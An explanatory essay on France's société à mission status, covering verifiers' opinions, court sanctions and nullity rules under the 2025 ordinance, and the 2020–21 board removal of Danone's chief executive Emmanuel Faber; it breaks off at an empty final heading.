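On 17 June 2026, Arthaud & Associés signed its opinion on Groupe SOS Consulting, an SAS that advises other organisations, particularly on measuring their social impact. The opinion covers 29 April 2024 to 31 December 2025. Two people worked on it between March and June 2026 and held four interviews. The interviewees included members of the mission committee, the company's mission manager, management and people outside the company.

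They first assessed whether the wording of the raison d'être and objectives fitted the company's business and was specific to it compared with that of other sociétés à mission in the sector. They also looked for precise terms instead of generic ones such as "sustainable" or "responsible", and checked that the company's revenue was not disconnected from its mission.

Next they considered the operational objectives, the practical targets the company had set under each objective in its statutes. They asked whether these targets could be verified and whether reaching them would convincingly show that the company was respecting the broader objective. Finally, they assessed the resources the company had used and tested samples of the data behind its indicators.

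Arthaud & Associés found no significant anomaly that cast doubt on whether the company had achieved the operational objectives it had defined or whether it had used adequate resources given its means and its management's action plan. It concluded that the company therefore respected all its objectives.

This reasoning depends heavily on targets and a plan that the company wrote itself. The accountants examined whether the targets were good evidence for the statutory objectives, which is the main protection against targets set too low. They also point out that no generally accepted framework exists for measuring such objectives, so companies can use different acceptable methods and readers cannot easily compare the results.

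The opinion gives "moderate assurance", which means that the accountants did limited checks and found nothing seriously wrong. They explain that higher assurance would have required more work. An opinion on the firm Axis Experts Conseils, published by PKF Arsilon (2024), gives the same level.

Arthaud & Associés reached one conclusion for all the objectives together, although the 2021 order calls for an assessment and a conclusion on each. The opinion doesn't list the objectives or give any results. A reader learns that the company passed, but has to look elsewhere to find out what it had promised to do.

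Groupe SOS Consulting's *Rapport de mission 2025* gives an average client satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5, based on 12 replies from 23 assignments completed in 2025. The committee noted that it was difficult to get enough replies, and the company plans to send the questionnaire as soon as it finishes each assignment.

The company has put two versions of this report on its website, with different figures for one indicator, the share of assignments followed by a meeting six months later. One gives 30 per cent, or 7 of the 23 assignments completed in 2025. The other gives 41 per cent, or 9 of the 22 completed between July 2024 and June 2025. The second calculation is probably fairer, because an assignment that ended in October 2025 could not have had its six-month meeting by the end of the year. But the difference also shows how much an indicator can change when a company changes what it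 counts, even if its conduct stays the same.

### How many companies publish an opinion

KPMG's study covered companies that had joined the Observatoire's list and published a committee report before 22 September 2022. The verifier's opinion was missing from 56 per cent of the reports, and KPMG concluded that companies too rarely respected the duty to publish it. Some of these companies may not have reached the deadline for their first opinion. The Observatoire counted 88 sociétés à mission at the end of 2020, according to the CFDT, and 726 in the first half of 2022, according to *La société à mission* (2023), a report by FIR, the French forum for responsible investment. Most of the companies on the list had therefore joined too recently to need an opinion.

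According to KPMG, 98 per cent of the opinions were positive, but it is unclear what total this percentage is based on. If 56 per cent of 50 reports lacked an opinion, 22 contained one, and no number of positive opinions out of 22 gives 98 per cent. KPMG may have found further opinions elsewhere or counted each objective separately. It also found comments in 68 per cent of opinions, usually about the indicators or the committee's make-up and role. These comments did not alter the verifiers' conclusions. KPMG expected the share of positive opinions to change in later years.

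A later and larger study, which machineasens summarises, deals better with the problem of deadlines. It searched the websites of 537 companies that had written a mission into their statutes between the end of 2019 and May 2022 for the verifiers' opinions. Even a small company that registered in May 2022 had to have its first check by about May 2024, and the study looks back on five years of the status, so almost all of the 537 should have had an opinion to publish. Only 24 per cent had published one, and only 13 per cent of those that had a mission from the day they were founded.

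Of the opinions the author found, 78 per cent were positive, so about 100 of the 537 companies, or fewer than one in five, had a positive opinion that the public could read. The rest had not necessarily failed. Some may have been checked but neglected to post the result, others may never have appointed a verifier, and some may have closed. The author thinks the reasons range from legitimate ones to bad faith.

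The gap between 98 and 78 per cent is probably partly due to selection, because KPMG studied companies that had already published a report, and these are likely to be more conscientious. On either figure, verifiers seldom reach a negative conclusion. The more serious weakness is that most companies do not publish the verifier's conclusion, and nobody is responsible for following up with them. The author recommends that the state designate an authority to monitor sociétés à mission, and that official information distinguish new entrants from compliant and non-compliant companies.

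### Whether companies mark their own work

Critics of the status object that a company writes its own objectives, sets the targets under them, and chooses the people who check them. KPMG's results give this objection some support. Only 40 per cent of the 50 companies had what KPMG considered a mission at the heart of their business, with a raison d'être and objectives that were demanding and specific to what they did. Half had set a target beyond the short term for at least one operational objective, and fewer than a third of those had set one four or more years ahead.

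The design of the objectives adds to the problem. ORÉE explains that the objectives in the statutes are legal commitments that a company should not change too often, and that they need not be measurable. The measurable targets for these objectives are outside the statutes, and the company can update them as often as necessary. According to FIR, a mission committee can also refine or change the indicators. This flexibility helps a company respond to new knowledge, but it also lets the company and its committee replace an indicator that the company is about to miss.

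It is not settled whether anyone should judge how demanding a mission is. Schnapper told the ORÉE group that this would be the committee's role. He left open whether the verifier should take over if there is no committee or the committee fails to do it. Arthaud & Associés assessed whether its client's objectives were precise and specific, but an objective can be both and still be easy to meet.

Defenders of the status reply that a company can learn from objectives it wrote itself. In *Qui parle au nom des entreprises ?*, a 2026 editorial in *L'Économie politique*, Kalinowski summarises an article by Pablo Maria that makes this case. Maria argues that, at best, a demanding mission opens a gap between what a company does now and what it has promised. The company then has to learn how to close the gap, and sometimes admit that it has not yet done so. A universal scoring grid would be less likely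 to have this effect, because the company could pass by doing what it already did.

This argument is persuasive for companies that choose demanding objectives, but the rules don't encourage that choice. After a negative opinion, the public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to remove the title, so a company that promises more has a greater risk of losing it. A company with vague objectives has less risk, and its customers see the same title. Public admission also helps only if the opinion is published, and three-quarters of the 537 companies had no opinion on their websites.

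## What happens when a company breaks its mission

Suppose Orvanne, the invented paint company, has promised in its statutes to remove nerve-damaging solvents from all its products by the end of 2028. In spring 2029 it still sells a varnish that contains them, and the verifier reports that it has missed the objective. A competitor, a sick painter or an unhappy shareholder might ask a court to remove the company's société à mission title, award damages or annul the decision to keep selling the varnish. The shareholders could also dismiss the directors. Only annulment would directly reverse the decision, and French law makes it very hard to obtain.

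### Losing the title

Article L. 210-11 of the Commercial Code, on French Business Law's site, contains the only sanction that Parliament designed for the status. The public prosecutor or "any interested person" can apply to the president of the court if the company does not meet one of the five conditions for the status, or if its verifier has concluded that it is not meeting one or more of its objectives. The president can then order the legal representative to remove the words "société à mission" from all the company's documents and websites. The order can carry an *astreinte*, a penalty that normally grows until the company complies.

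Service-Public gives a competitor and an employee as examples of interested persons, so the competitor that gave up harmful solvents ten years before Orvanne could apply. It also lists failings for which a company can lose the title even if it has met its objectives, such as having no mission committee, denying the committee documents or missing the deadline for the verifier's check.

The sanction was originally narrower. *Amendement no 2422* (Dubost and Lescure, 2018) proposed a court-ordered "exit from mission" for a company whose committee had failed to monitor for two financial years in a row. Under that version, Orvanne could have missed every objective and kept the title as long as its committee continued monitoring. The final law added the verifier's opinion as a ground for the sanction.

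Even so, a missed objective is a ground only if the verifier has concluded that the company missed it. If the verifier excuses Orvanne's delay, a competitor with laboratory proof that the varnish still contains the solvent cannot use this ground. The same seems to be true if the verifier finds that no conclusion is possible, because the article requires a conclusion that the company is not meeting an objective. A company with poor records could therefore be safer than one whose records prove a failure.

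The president decides in *référé*, a fast procedure that produces a provisional order. According to *Assignation en référé*, a guide from the registry of the Paris commercial court, the president can change or withdraw the order if circumstances change. Orvanne could presumably ask for this once it had replaced the solvent. Article L. 210-11 does not stop a company from declaring the status again later.

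The order changes only what the company may call itself. Orvanne could go on selling the varnish, and the objective would remain in its statutes until the shareholders voted to remove it. Directors who no longer cared about the title would have little reason to fear losing it. The sanction is stronger when other people value the title. In *Les conséquences des innovations de la loi Pacte*, an article in a student law review, Bouteille (2020) suggests that customers might abandon a company that lost it, and that investors might make the status a condition of investing. If investors did so, the company could also face claims under its investment contract.

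There appears to be no published decision in which a court has ordered a company to drop the title of société à mission. A likely explanation is that an applicant has to pay for a case and wins only a change of wording. Full compliance is probably not the reason, since most of the companies in the machineasens study had published no verifier's opinion. *Repenser la place des entreprises dans la société* (Rocher and Mialon, 2021), a report to the government on the PACTE law, describes several companies that had obtained the status without putting objectives or monitoring arrangements in their statutes. Rocher and Mialon also heard of a registrar who had refused a company because its statutes did not name the committee's members, which the law does not require.

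The president of a commercial court has a wider power in *référé* to prevent imminent damage or stop a clearly unlawful disturbance. Someone could try to use it to suspend sales of the varnish. But the case would rest on the danger to painters, and the broken objective would at most support it, so the claimant could bring the same case against a paint company with no mission.

### Claims for damages

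According to Service-Public, a company that breaks a clause on its purpose or mission may have to pay damages, and so may its directors. Under the ordinary rules of civil liability, a claimant must prove a fault, a loss, and that the fault caused the loss.

Rocher and Mialon reprint part of a legal article on how these rules would apply to a raison d'être. An outsider can sue the company under article 1240 of the Civil Code, the general rule that whoever causes damage by their fault must repair it. The commitment has to be precise enough for a court to recognise a breach, and the more precise it is, the greater the company's risk of liability. Orvanne's promise names a class of solvents and a date, so a breach would be easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove that the IT company Atos had failed to "contribute to shaping the information space", a phrase Rocher and Mialon quote from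 its raison d'être. Bouteille notes that companies tend to use general terms to keep their freedom to manage, which also makes a breach difficult to prove.

According to the article, associations are likely to bring most of the claims. France has about 450 non-governmental organisations, in addition to its consumer associations. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and commercial cases, lets an association sue without special authorisation if the claim falls within the association's purpose. A group that campaigns for painters' health could therefore probably take Orvanne to court.

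Proving a loss is harder. A painter with nerve damage has clearly suffered a loss but could sue over the harmful product anyway, and the broken promise would only be further evidence of fault. A competitor would have to show that customers chose Orvanne's varnish because of the promise. A painter who has used the varnish and is still healthy may have nothing to claim for. Promises to prevent harm are generally hard to enforce through damages, because the claim becomes strong only after the harm has happened.

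The directors' position is different. Article L. 225-251 of the Commercial Code and its counterpart in the Civil Code make directors liable to the company and to outsiders for breaching the statutes, so a claimant doesn't also have to show that the decision was bad management. But every possible claimant faces an obstacle:

- The company can sue its directors, but the people who run it are unlikely to sue themselves. A shareholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf, in what lawyers call an action *ut singuli*. Few do, since any damages go to the company. The company must also have lost something, and if the varnish was profitable, the breach may have made it richer.
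- A shareholder who sues for a personal loss will usually point to a fall in the share price. French courts treat this as a consequence of the company's own loss, so the claim very often fails.
- An outsider has to prove that the director's fault was separable from the job (*faute détachable*), which means roughly that it was so serious that it cannot count as part of a director's normal work. The article that Rocher and Mialon reprint considers this very difficult to prove for a raison d'être, which is often vague and concerns the long term.

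A precise objective would make it easier to prove that Orvanne's directors had breached the statutes. It would not remove any of these obstacles.

### Dismissing the directors

Because claims against directors are so difficult, the reprinted article concludes that in most cases the real sanction would be dismissal by the shareholders. The government's impact study for the PACTE bill similarly suggested that dismissal could be the penalty for the most serious breaches.

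In an SA the shareholders can already remove directors without giving a reason, so the mission gives them no new power. The mission matters more for managers who can claim compensation if the company dismisses them without good cause. Bouteille argues that ignoring the mission could easily count as good cause. A manager could answer that the decision struck a reasonable balance between the raison d'être and the corporate interest.

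The mission can also protect a manager. Bouteille's example is Camif, a furniture retailer that adopted a statutory raison d'être in 2017 and refused to take part in the Black Friday sales. Its chief executive, accused of costing shareholders money, replied that taking part would have contradicted the company's mission. She cites no court ruling, so the example doesn't show whether a court would accept this argument.

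The threat of dismissal enforces a mission only if shareholders want it enforced. Orvanne's shareholders could remove directors who kept the harmful varnish on sale, but they could also remove directors who withdrew it and cut the dividend. Painters, employees and the mission committee have no vote on either decision. Managers can therefore cite the mission to answer criticism, but it doesn't protect their jobs.

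### Why a court will rarely annul the decision

Nullity is a court's annulment of a decision made by a company's governing bodies, such as a board or shareholder resolution. It would be the most useful remedy for someone who wanted Orvanne to keep its promise, because the company could no longer rely on the decision that broke it.

French courts were reluctant to annul company decisions for breach of the statutes even before the rules changed in 2025. In the *Larzul* case of 2010, the Cour de cassation held that such a breach justified annulment only if it was in substance a breach of a mandatory legal rule. The court made an exception where a mandatory rule allowed companies to adapt it in their statutes. ANSA, the French association of share companies, says this rarely happened in practice. CREDA (2025) contrasts French law with Italian law, under which claimants can challenge a share company's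 decision for breaching the statutes.

In 2023 the court ruled that any interested person could seek to annul a collective decision of an SAS that breached the statutes' own rules for such decisions, if the breach was likely to affect the result (CREDA, 2023). The public prosecutor can also seek this broad kind of nullity, called absolute nullity, under article 1180 of the Civil Code (CREDA, 2026).

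The government then rewrote the rules by ordinance, which is legislation that it makes with Parliament's permission. The Ministère de la Justice's *Ordonnance no 2025-229 du 12 mars 2025* (2025) has applied since 1 October 2025, except for a provision on auditors that takes effect in January 2027. The government sent the Sénat a bill to ratify the ordinance without changes. ANSA reports that the aims included making company decisions more secure. Practitioners had warned that annulling one decision could invalidate a series of later ones.

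Article 1844-10 of the Civil Code now allows a court to annul a company decision only for breach of a mandatory provision of company law or on a ground that would make any contract void. It then excludes the two arguments that someone defending a mission would most naturally use:

- A breach of the last paragraph of article 1833, which contains the duty to consider social and environmental issues, is not a ground for nullity. The PACTE law had already excluded it in 2019, and Bouteille calls the duty symbolic for that reason.
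- A breach of the statutes is not a ground for nullity unless a law provides otherwise.

A court therefore could not annul the Orvanne board's decision on the grounds that the directors had ignored the medical study or broken the 2028 promise.

A claimant might still argue that Orvanne's directors broke a mandatory provision if the minutes showed that they had never discussed the company's raison d'être. The Commercial Code separately requires the board of an SA to take the raison d'être into account, and the new article 1844-10 does not exclude that rule by name. But a committee of financial lawyers, quoted by Rocher and Mialon, concluded in 2020 that a decision contrary to a raison d'être should not in principle be void. Even if the claimant won, the board could discuss the raison d'être properly and take the same decision again.

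The other argument is abuse of majority, a doctrine the courts developed to annul shareholders' votes that go against the corporate interest and serve the majority at the expense of the minority. According to Bouteille, the rapporteurs said during the PACTE debates that excluding article 1833 would leave this doctrine intact. The doctrine could help a minority shareholder of Orvanne, but it was not designed to protect painters.

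The ordinance also limits what a court can annul. According to ANSA, a "company decision" does not include contracts with third parties or the opinions and recommendations of committees, so a claimant could not use these rules to undo Orvanne's contract with its solvent supplier. There may also be no decision to annul if the directors let the 2028 deadline pass and went on as before.

### The exception for an SAS

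Under new article L. 227-20-1 of the Commercial Code, an SAS can choose a stricter rule by providing in its statutes that decisions taken in breach of them are void. ANSA expects this freedom to cause a great deal of litigation. The article does not extend the option to an SA, so a listed company cannot use it.

A clause of this kind does not make annulment automatic. A claimant must still satisfy article 1844-12-1 of the Civil Code, which ANSA calls the "triple test". A court can annul the decision only if all three of these conditions are met:

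1. The claimant has suffered harm because the breach damaged the interest that the rule protects.
2. The breach influenced the outcome of the decision.
3. On the day of the judgment, the consequences of annulment for the corporate interest are not excessive compared with the damage to the protected interest.

Suppose Orvanne were an SAS. Its statutes forbid the board to approve any production plan that includes nerve-damaging solvents after 2028, and provide that any plan approved in breach is void. In January 2029 the board approves a plan that includes the varnish.

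Many claims could fail because the claimant must show harm. The rule protects painters' health, so a shareholder who sues because he is proud of the company's mission might not have suffered the right kind of harm. A painter who uses the varnish would have a better argument, but it is unclear whether courts will let an outsider enforce a clause in an SAS's statutes. The ordinance deleted the old SAS rule that let any interested person sue, and the new article does not say who can. The public prosecutor, who can ask a court to remove the title, would also struggle to show harm of their own.

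It should be easier to show that the breach influenced the decision, because a board that had respected the ban could not have approved the plan. A purely procedural rule would give less protection, because if the statutes only required the board to consult the mission committee first, Orvanne could argue that the directors would have approved the plan whatever the committee said.

The greatest uncertainty is how the court will weigh the harm to Orvanne against the risk of nerve damage to painters, because the ordinance gives no method for comparing the two. The varnish is Orvanne's best-selling product, and withdrawing it might lead to job losses or threaten the company's survival. The court considers the situation on the day of its judgment, so money Orvanne has spent on production since the decision could count against annulment. A slow case may therefore help Orvanne even though it broke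 its promise.

Other provisions limit claims and their effects. The claimant has two years to sue, down from three. The court can postpone when an annulment takes effect if annulling the decision retroactively would have clearly excessive effects on the corporate interest. An irregular appointment does not normally invalidate later decisions by the appointed person or body. If Orvanne's statutes reserved a board seat for a doctor and the company gave it to someone else, the board's decisions about the varnish would generally stand.

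The ordinance exempts some rules from the triple test. For example, a court can annul a payment that breaks the rules on executive pay at listed companies without asking whether the consequences would be excessive. The government could have exempted missions too, but none of the exemptions covers article L. 210-10 or a company's social objectives.

### What French courts have decided

No published French judgment appears to award damages for breach of a mission or to apply the new SAS clause to one. Rocher and Mialon cite a judgment of 20 December 2019 in which a Paris court described the raison d'être as a set of optional principles that guide a company in its activities, with the company's own interest as the aim. They quote it for this definition and do not report that the court found a breach.

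The definition would not help someone trying to enforce a mission against a company's wishes. If the raison d'être serves the company's interest, directors can argue that they must set it aside when the two conflict. But the judgment came only seven months after the PACTE law, and the court described a raison d'être in general terms. A société à mission also has objectives, and a judge might treat a dated, measurable objective more strictly.

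### Proposals for stronger sanctions

Reformers have mostly tried to make missions more credible without giving courts more power. Bris Rocher, who ran the cosmetics group Groupe Rocher, and his rapporteur Anselme Mialon interviewed more than 200 people for their 2021 report. Many could see the legal and reputational risks of the new arrangements but not the benefits. Others thought the rules too flexible to be credible. In a survey the report cites, 69 per cent of 1,500 employees considered a raison d'être mainly a communication exercise.

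Their report made 14 recommendations, five of them about credibility. It recommended that companies with a statutory raison d'être report to shareholders every year on what they had done to pursue it, and that at least 20 per cent of the variable pay of managers and employees depend on non-financial criteria linked to it. It also recommended that every société à mission, whatever its size, be required to publish a simplified sustainability report from 2027. The other two credibility recommendations concerned the respective roles of the board and the mission committee, and the work of the verifier. None of these recommendations would let a court do more than remove a company's société à mission title.

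The pay proposal could affect behaviour most directly, because it would give Orvanne's directors a personal reason to replace the solvent, but the company would still choose the criteria. In CREDA's *Le rapport Rocher* (2021), the law lecturer Matthieu Zolomian questioned why the proposal should extend to employees, who have little influence over whether a company respects its raison d'être. He also noted the report's finding that the status already brings heavy burdens and few advantages. Additional duties would worsen this imbalance. Rocher and Mialon decided against a tax advantage, partly because the state would have to impose stricter conditions in return.

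They wrote that the possibility of liability makes a raison d'être binding and credible, although companies gave the same risk as a reason for staying away. Harsher sanctions would probably increase both effects. Fewer companies would register, and companies would have more incentive to write vague objectives.

The Jean-Jaurès Foundation returned to the subject with the Socialist group in the National Assembly. In *Pour un nouvel esprit d’entreprise*, Potier, Duverger and colleagues (2026) argue that a mission in the statutes commits present and future shareholders and gives stakeholders a basis for challenging the company's choices. They see the American benefit corporation, by contrast, as mainly a protection for directors. Their 22 proposals are meant to lead to a bill. The first would change the Commercial Code to require the board's strategy to be *consistent* with the raison d'être,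 which the board now only has to take into account. Large companies would also have to adopt a mission, which the annual meeting would debate and vote on.

A duty of consistency would be a real change, because a board that only has to take a principle into account can still adopt a strategy that contradicts it. The duty would also be in the Code and not just in the company's statutes, so a claimant could argue that breaching it was a ground for nullity even in an SA. But the proposal does not mention nullity, and a court would still have to apply the triple test unless the law made an exception.

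Compulsory missions are harder to defend. Many of the people Rocher and Mialon interviewed accepted that Parliament had never intended the raison d'être and the status for every company. A board that did not want a mission could comply by writing something harmless, and a duty to be consistent with that text would not constrain anyone. Compulsory missions could therefore weaken the stricter rule proposed alongside them.

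The foundation's second proposal would strengthen article 1833 by replacing "taking into consideration" social and environmental issues with a phrase closer to "taking account of" them. This might influence how judges assess a director's fault in a claim for damages, but it would not help anyone annul a decision, because article 1844-10 would still exclude that paragraph of article 1833 from the grounds for nullity.

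## How Danone's board removed Emmanuel Faber

Danone makes yoghurt, plant-based drinks, baby food and bottled water under brands such as Activia, Alpro and Evian. In 2020 it had more than 100,000 employees and sales of €23.6 billion. Its leaders had talked about a social purpose for almost fifty years before France created a legal status for companies that have one. Danone traces its "dual project", the idea that a business should pursue economic and social goals together, to 1972, when Antoine Riboud, who built the modern group, argued for it at a national employers' conference.

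His son Franck ran Danone until 2014, when Emmanuel Faber became chief executive. Faber had worked for the consultancy Bain and the bank Barings before joining Danone in 1997. In 2017 he also became chairman, which made him *président-directeur général*. *Homo Faber*, by the political scientist Offerlé (2021), describes him as a manager who owned only some shares in the company. Faber had no block of votes to protect him, so he needed the support of the other directors.

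### The statutes that shareholders approved

In May 2020 the board recommended that shareholders adopt the status of société à mission. Danone's *Update on 2020 Annual General Meeting* (2020) presents this as a natural step for a company that had defined its mission in 2005 and whose largest subsidiary, Danone North America, was already a public benefit corporation. The new statutes gave Danone the purpose of bringing "health through food to as many people as possible". They also set four objectives:

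1. improve people's health locally, through healthier products, brands that encourage better choices and the promotion of better eating habits;
2. preserve and renew the planet's resources, by supporting regenerative agriculture, protecting the water cycle and reusing more packaging;
3. let Danone's people "create new futures", by giving each employee the chance to influence the company's decisions, locally and globally;
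4. foster inclusive growth, through equal opportunities at work, support for the most vulnerable business partners and everyday products that more people can afford.

None of the objectives has a figure or a date, so a verifier would have to rely on the targets Danone set under them. The statutes also describe the objectives as part of Danone's "model of profitable and sustainable growth". A director who thought profits were too low could therefore cite the same text as a director who wanted to spend more on farming or packaging. The objectives do not cover who should run the company.

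On 26 June 2020, shareholders voted on the mission in a closed session because of the pandemic. Holders of 63.5 per cent of the capital took part, and more than 99 per cent of the votes were in favour, above the two-thirds an SA needs to amend its statutes. Shareholders also approved a dividend of €2.10 a share, the amount the board had planned before the pandemic, so they could vote for the mission without giving up any income that year.

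Faber told them that they had just toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the American economist who argued that a business's social responsibility is to increase its profits. According to Offerlé, he added that anyone worried by this could take comfort, because plenty of statues remained.

### The members of the mission committee

The board appointed the mission committee. Danone's *Annual General Meeting of June 26, 2020* (2020) lists ten members, eight of them outside experts. The experts included Sharan Burrow, who led the International Trade Union Confederation, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former finance minister of Nigeria, and Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation. Rose Marcario, who had run the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, was the first chair. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, joined as a member and later became chair. Besides the eight experts,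 the committee included Emna Lahmer, who worked in purchasing at Danone, and Guido Barilla, chairman of the pasta maker Barilla and an independent director of Danone.

Danone expected the committee to review and challenge its plans on subjects such as nutrition, water, agriculture, packaging and social innovation. It did not ask the committee to advise on appointing or dismissing the chief executive.

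### A company behind its rivals

The pandemic closed cafés, hotels and restaurants, and at the June meeting Danone expected its bottled water sales to fall by about 30 per cent in the second quarter. It estimated that keeping its factories and deliveries running would cost about €100 million extra in the first half of the year. It had also guaranteed all its employees' wages until the end of June and made about €300 million available to farmers, suppliers and smaller customers, mostly as credit and longer payment terms.

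Danone's shares fell 27 per cent in 2020, according to Das in *Danone's CEO In The Spotlight After Activist Calls For Shake-Up*. Its recurring operating margin, the share of sales left after normal operating costs, fell to 14 per cent from 15.2 per cent in 2019, according to Offerlé. The equivalent margins were 17.7 per cent for Nestlé and 18.5 per cent for Unilever.

Investors complained about a longer period, the years since Faber became chief executive in 2014, and several comparisons circulated. The trade publication Food Dive reported figures from a letter that the fund Bluebell Capital Partners had sent to Danone, and Offerlé quotes others that Bluebell gave to *Le Monde*. Reuters, in a story carried by the supermarket magazine ESM, and Cantale (2021), a finance professor at the business school IMD, each made their own calculations.

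| Source | Measure | Danone | Nestlé | Unilever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebell's letter, November 2020, in Food Dive | Total return | 21% | 97% | 101% |
| Bluebell in *Le Monde*, February 2021, in Offerlé | Total return | 29% | 79% | 72% |
| Reuters, March 2021, in ESM | Share price | about 11% | not given | more than 50% |
| Cantale, March 2021 | Share price | 3% | more than 45% | 70% |

Total return includes dividends and the share price does not, and the results also depend on the start and end dates, but Danone is far behind in every comparison. In its defence, the company pointed out that its sales, excluding acquisitions, had grown by an average of 3.1 per cent a year between 2014 and 2019.

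### Local First and the split inside the board

On 23 November 2020 Danone announced a reorganisation called Local First. The company had separate divisions for dairy and plant-based food, water, and specialised nutrition such as baby milk, and Faber wanted to organise it by geography instead. According to Just Food, the plan would create six zones, each with its own leadership team, and remove a fifth of the company's product lines. Danone would cut up to 2,000 jobs, nearly 400 of them in France, and save about €1 billion by 2023. FoodBev Media's *Danone to focus on value after Bluebell demands CEO replacement* (2021) reports that Danone promised to return to profitable growth in the second half of 2021 and reach an operating margin above 15 per cent by 2022.

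The directors were already divided. Two people familiar with the group told Reuters that some of Faber's strategy changes had led to disputes on the board and that his sometimes rigid style had lost him allies. Cécile Cabanis, the finance director, had clashed with him over strategy and left her post in October but kept her board seat. Local First then caused further disagreement. The sources for these accounts were anonymous, and Danone declined to comment on board discussions.

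An article in *Le Monde*, quoted by Petit (2023) in *Affaire Danone*, described a company-wide split between operational managers, who had lived through repeated reorganisations and cuts to their brands' budgets, and sustainability specialists, who strongly supported Faber. One executive complained that when Faber visited a country he went to see farmers instead of reviewing the business. According to *Le Monde*, both camps had allies on the board, and some directors had been worried since the third quarter of 2019, when Danone unexpectedly revised its sales growth forecast.

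In December the board tried to address some of the criticism. After talks with shareholders, and on Faber's proposal, it unanimously created a committee to monitor the reorganisation (Danone, 2020). It made Cabanis a vice-chair. It also appointed Gilles Schnepp, a former head of the electrical equipment maker Legrand, as a director and planned to make him lead independent director, the board member to whom investors can take concerns about the chairman. Faber welcomed the appointment of Schnepp, who replaced him as chairman three months later.

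### Bluebell's letter

Bluebell was a small London fund that had already pressed for changes at the fashion company Hugo Boss and the Italian bank Mediobanca. Its co-founder Giuseppe Bivona told Reuters that the fund became interested in Danone in the summer of 2020, when it saw signs of "a strong level of discomfort within the board".

On 19 November, four days before Danone announced Local First, Bluebell wrote privately to Michel Landel, then the lead independent director. It asked the board to separate the posts of chairman and chief executive and to look for a new chief executive. According to Bloomberg's *Activist Investor Bluebell Pushes for Removal of Danone CEO* (2021), the fund wrote that Faber had missed most of the goals he had set in 2017. It also thought that Danone had destroyed value by buying WhiteWave, an American maker of milk substitutes, in a deal worth more than $10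 billion.

The letter stayed private for two months, until the French business magazine *Challenges* revealed it on 18 January 2021. Danone's shares rose 2.1 per cent that day. Danone said it valued constructive dialogue with all its shareholders, but did not comment on Faber's position. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought talk of a new chief executive would lift the shares for a while, but warned that new managers would have no quick fix.

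Bluebell never disclosed how many shares it held. French rules require investors to declare a holding once it passes 5 per cent, so Bluebell had less than that. Reuters reported that Bluebell's stake was far smaller than the 3 per cent held by Artisan Partners, the American fund manager that joined the campaign in February.

### Artisan's demands

Artisan had about $1.6 billion invested in Danone, just over 3 per cent of the shares, and described itself as the third-largest shareholder. On 11 February it published a letter to Schnepp from two of its portfolio managers, *Letter from Artisan Global Value Strategy and Artisan International Value Strategy* (O'Keefe and Samra, 2021). They praised Danone's brands but wrote that its sales had grown more slowly than its markets, its margins were below those of its peers and it had invested too little in new products. They thought the pandemic had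 made things worse, but that the main problems were several years old.

They asked Danone to separate the two top posts and remove former managers from the board. They had also drawn up a plan with Jan Bennink, a former president of Danone's dairy division, and wanted to present it before the board made any important decision about strategy or leadership. They wrote that the plan did not involve selling or breaking up the company.

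O'Keefe and Samra said that they preferred not to go public and that doing so was not part of how they invested. They described themselves as constructive shareholders with a very long-term horizon, and their teams had held shares in companies such as Unilever and Diageo for more than ten years. Artisan was therefore a less typical activist than Bluebell, which bought its shares to campaign.

On 17 February, UITA (2021), the international federation of food workers' unions, wrote to the board to defend Danone. It said few companies could boast of a social model like Danone's, and praised the company's willingness to negotiate binding agreements with unions despite sometimes disagreeing with them. The federation had no shares to vote, so it could only try to persuade the directors.

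Danone published its 2020 results on 19 February. A week later Artisan's managers wrote again, this time to the whole board. *Letter from the Artisan Global Value Strategy* (O'Keefe and Samra, 2021) contrasted the fall in Danone's specialised nutrition sales with growth at Nestlé and at Abbott, an American maker of baby milk. The managers also criticised Faber over Local First, saying he was now cutting overheads his own team had created, selling brands it had bought and dismissing people it had hired. They called these "hallmarks of management failure" and asked for a new chief executive with experience in consumer goods.

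### The compromise of 1 March

The board met on Monday 1 March. Danone (2021) announced that the board would separate the posts of chairman and chief executive, as Faber had proposed, once it had found a new chief executive. Faber would then stay on as non-executive chairman, leading the board but not managing the business. Until then he would keep both jobs, with the "full confidence and unanimous support of the Board". Schnepp became a vice-chair alongside Cabanis, and Jean-Michel Severino, a director for ten years, replaced Landel as lead independent director.

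The investors got the separation they had asked for, but Faber still led the board that would choose and supervise his successor. Danone's shares closed 2 per cent lower the next day. Bluebell wrote to Schnepp to ask for an independent chairman. Just Food quotes Bluebell's argument that a new chief executive must be free to set strategy "unconstrained by the decisions of the previous management".

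Artisan Partners' *Letter from the Artisan Global Value Strategy* (2021), dated 3 March, makes the same objection. With Faber as chairman, a new chief executive could only carry out his strategy, and Artisan doubted that a first-rate candidate would accept the job on those terms. It asked the board to do three things:

- appoint an independent chairman, for which it suggested Schnepp;
- delay or cancel Local First until a new chief executive had assessed it;
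- add at least one director with experience of consumer products.

Faber's support on the board was also weakening. He kept promoting Local First in public, although the directors had not voted on it on 1 March. This irritated some of them, a person close to the group told Reuters. According to Offerlé, press reports suggested that Faber meant to keep much of his power as chairman and to delay the search for a successor for several months, until his reforms were in place. Danone had announced on 1 March that the search had begun. Offerlé writes that Faber's closest supporters, including Franck Riboud, then abandoned him.

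### The vote of 14 March

The board voted to remove Faber from both posts at an extraordinary meeting on Sunday 14 March. Thirteen days earlier, Danone had announced the directors' unanimous support for him.

Danone published the decision the next morning in English and French. In English, Danone (2021) wrote that the board had decided that Faber "will step down". The French version is clearer that the board removed him, stating that it *a mis fin aux fonctions* (ended his duties) as chairman and chief executive (Danone, 2021). Neither version gives a vote count, so it is not known how many directors opposed the decision.

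Schnepp became non-executive chairman immediately. Véronique Penchienati-Bosetta, who ran Danone's international business, became interim chief executive, with Shane Grant, the head of its North American business, as her deputy. Danone hired a recruitment firm to find a permanent successor. The shares rose about 3 per cent on 15 March, to €59.90, according to FIRSTonline. Artisan Partners welcomed the decision in its *Statement from the Artisan Global Value Strategy* (2021). A Danone spokesman told Reuters that Local First, including the job cuts, was still going ahead, so Artisan had not yet got everything it had asked for.

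On 17 May the board appointed Antoine de Saint-Affrique, who had long experience in consumer goods, as chief executive from 15 September. By then Faber had also left the board. In July Danone (2021) announced that all the directors who had served with him, including Franck Riboud, would leave at the shareholders' meetings of 2022 and 2023, except Schnepp and the two employee representatives. Artisan increased its holding. Reuters' *Activist investors target food, consumer goods companies* reported in September 2023 that it had become Danone's largest shareholder, with 7 per cent.

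### Who decided

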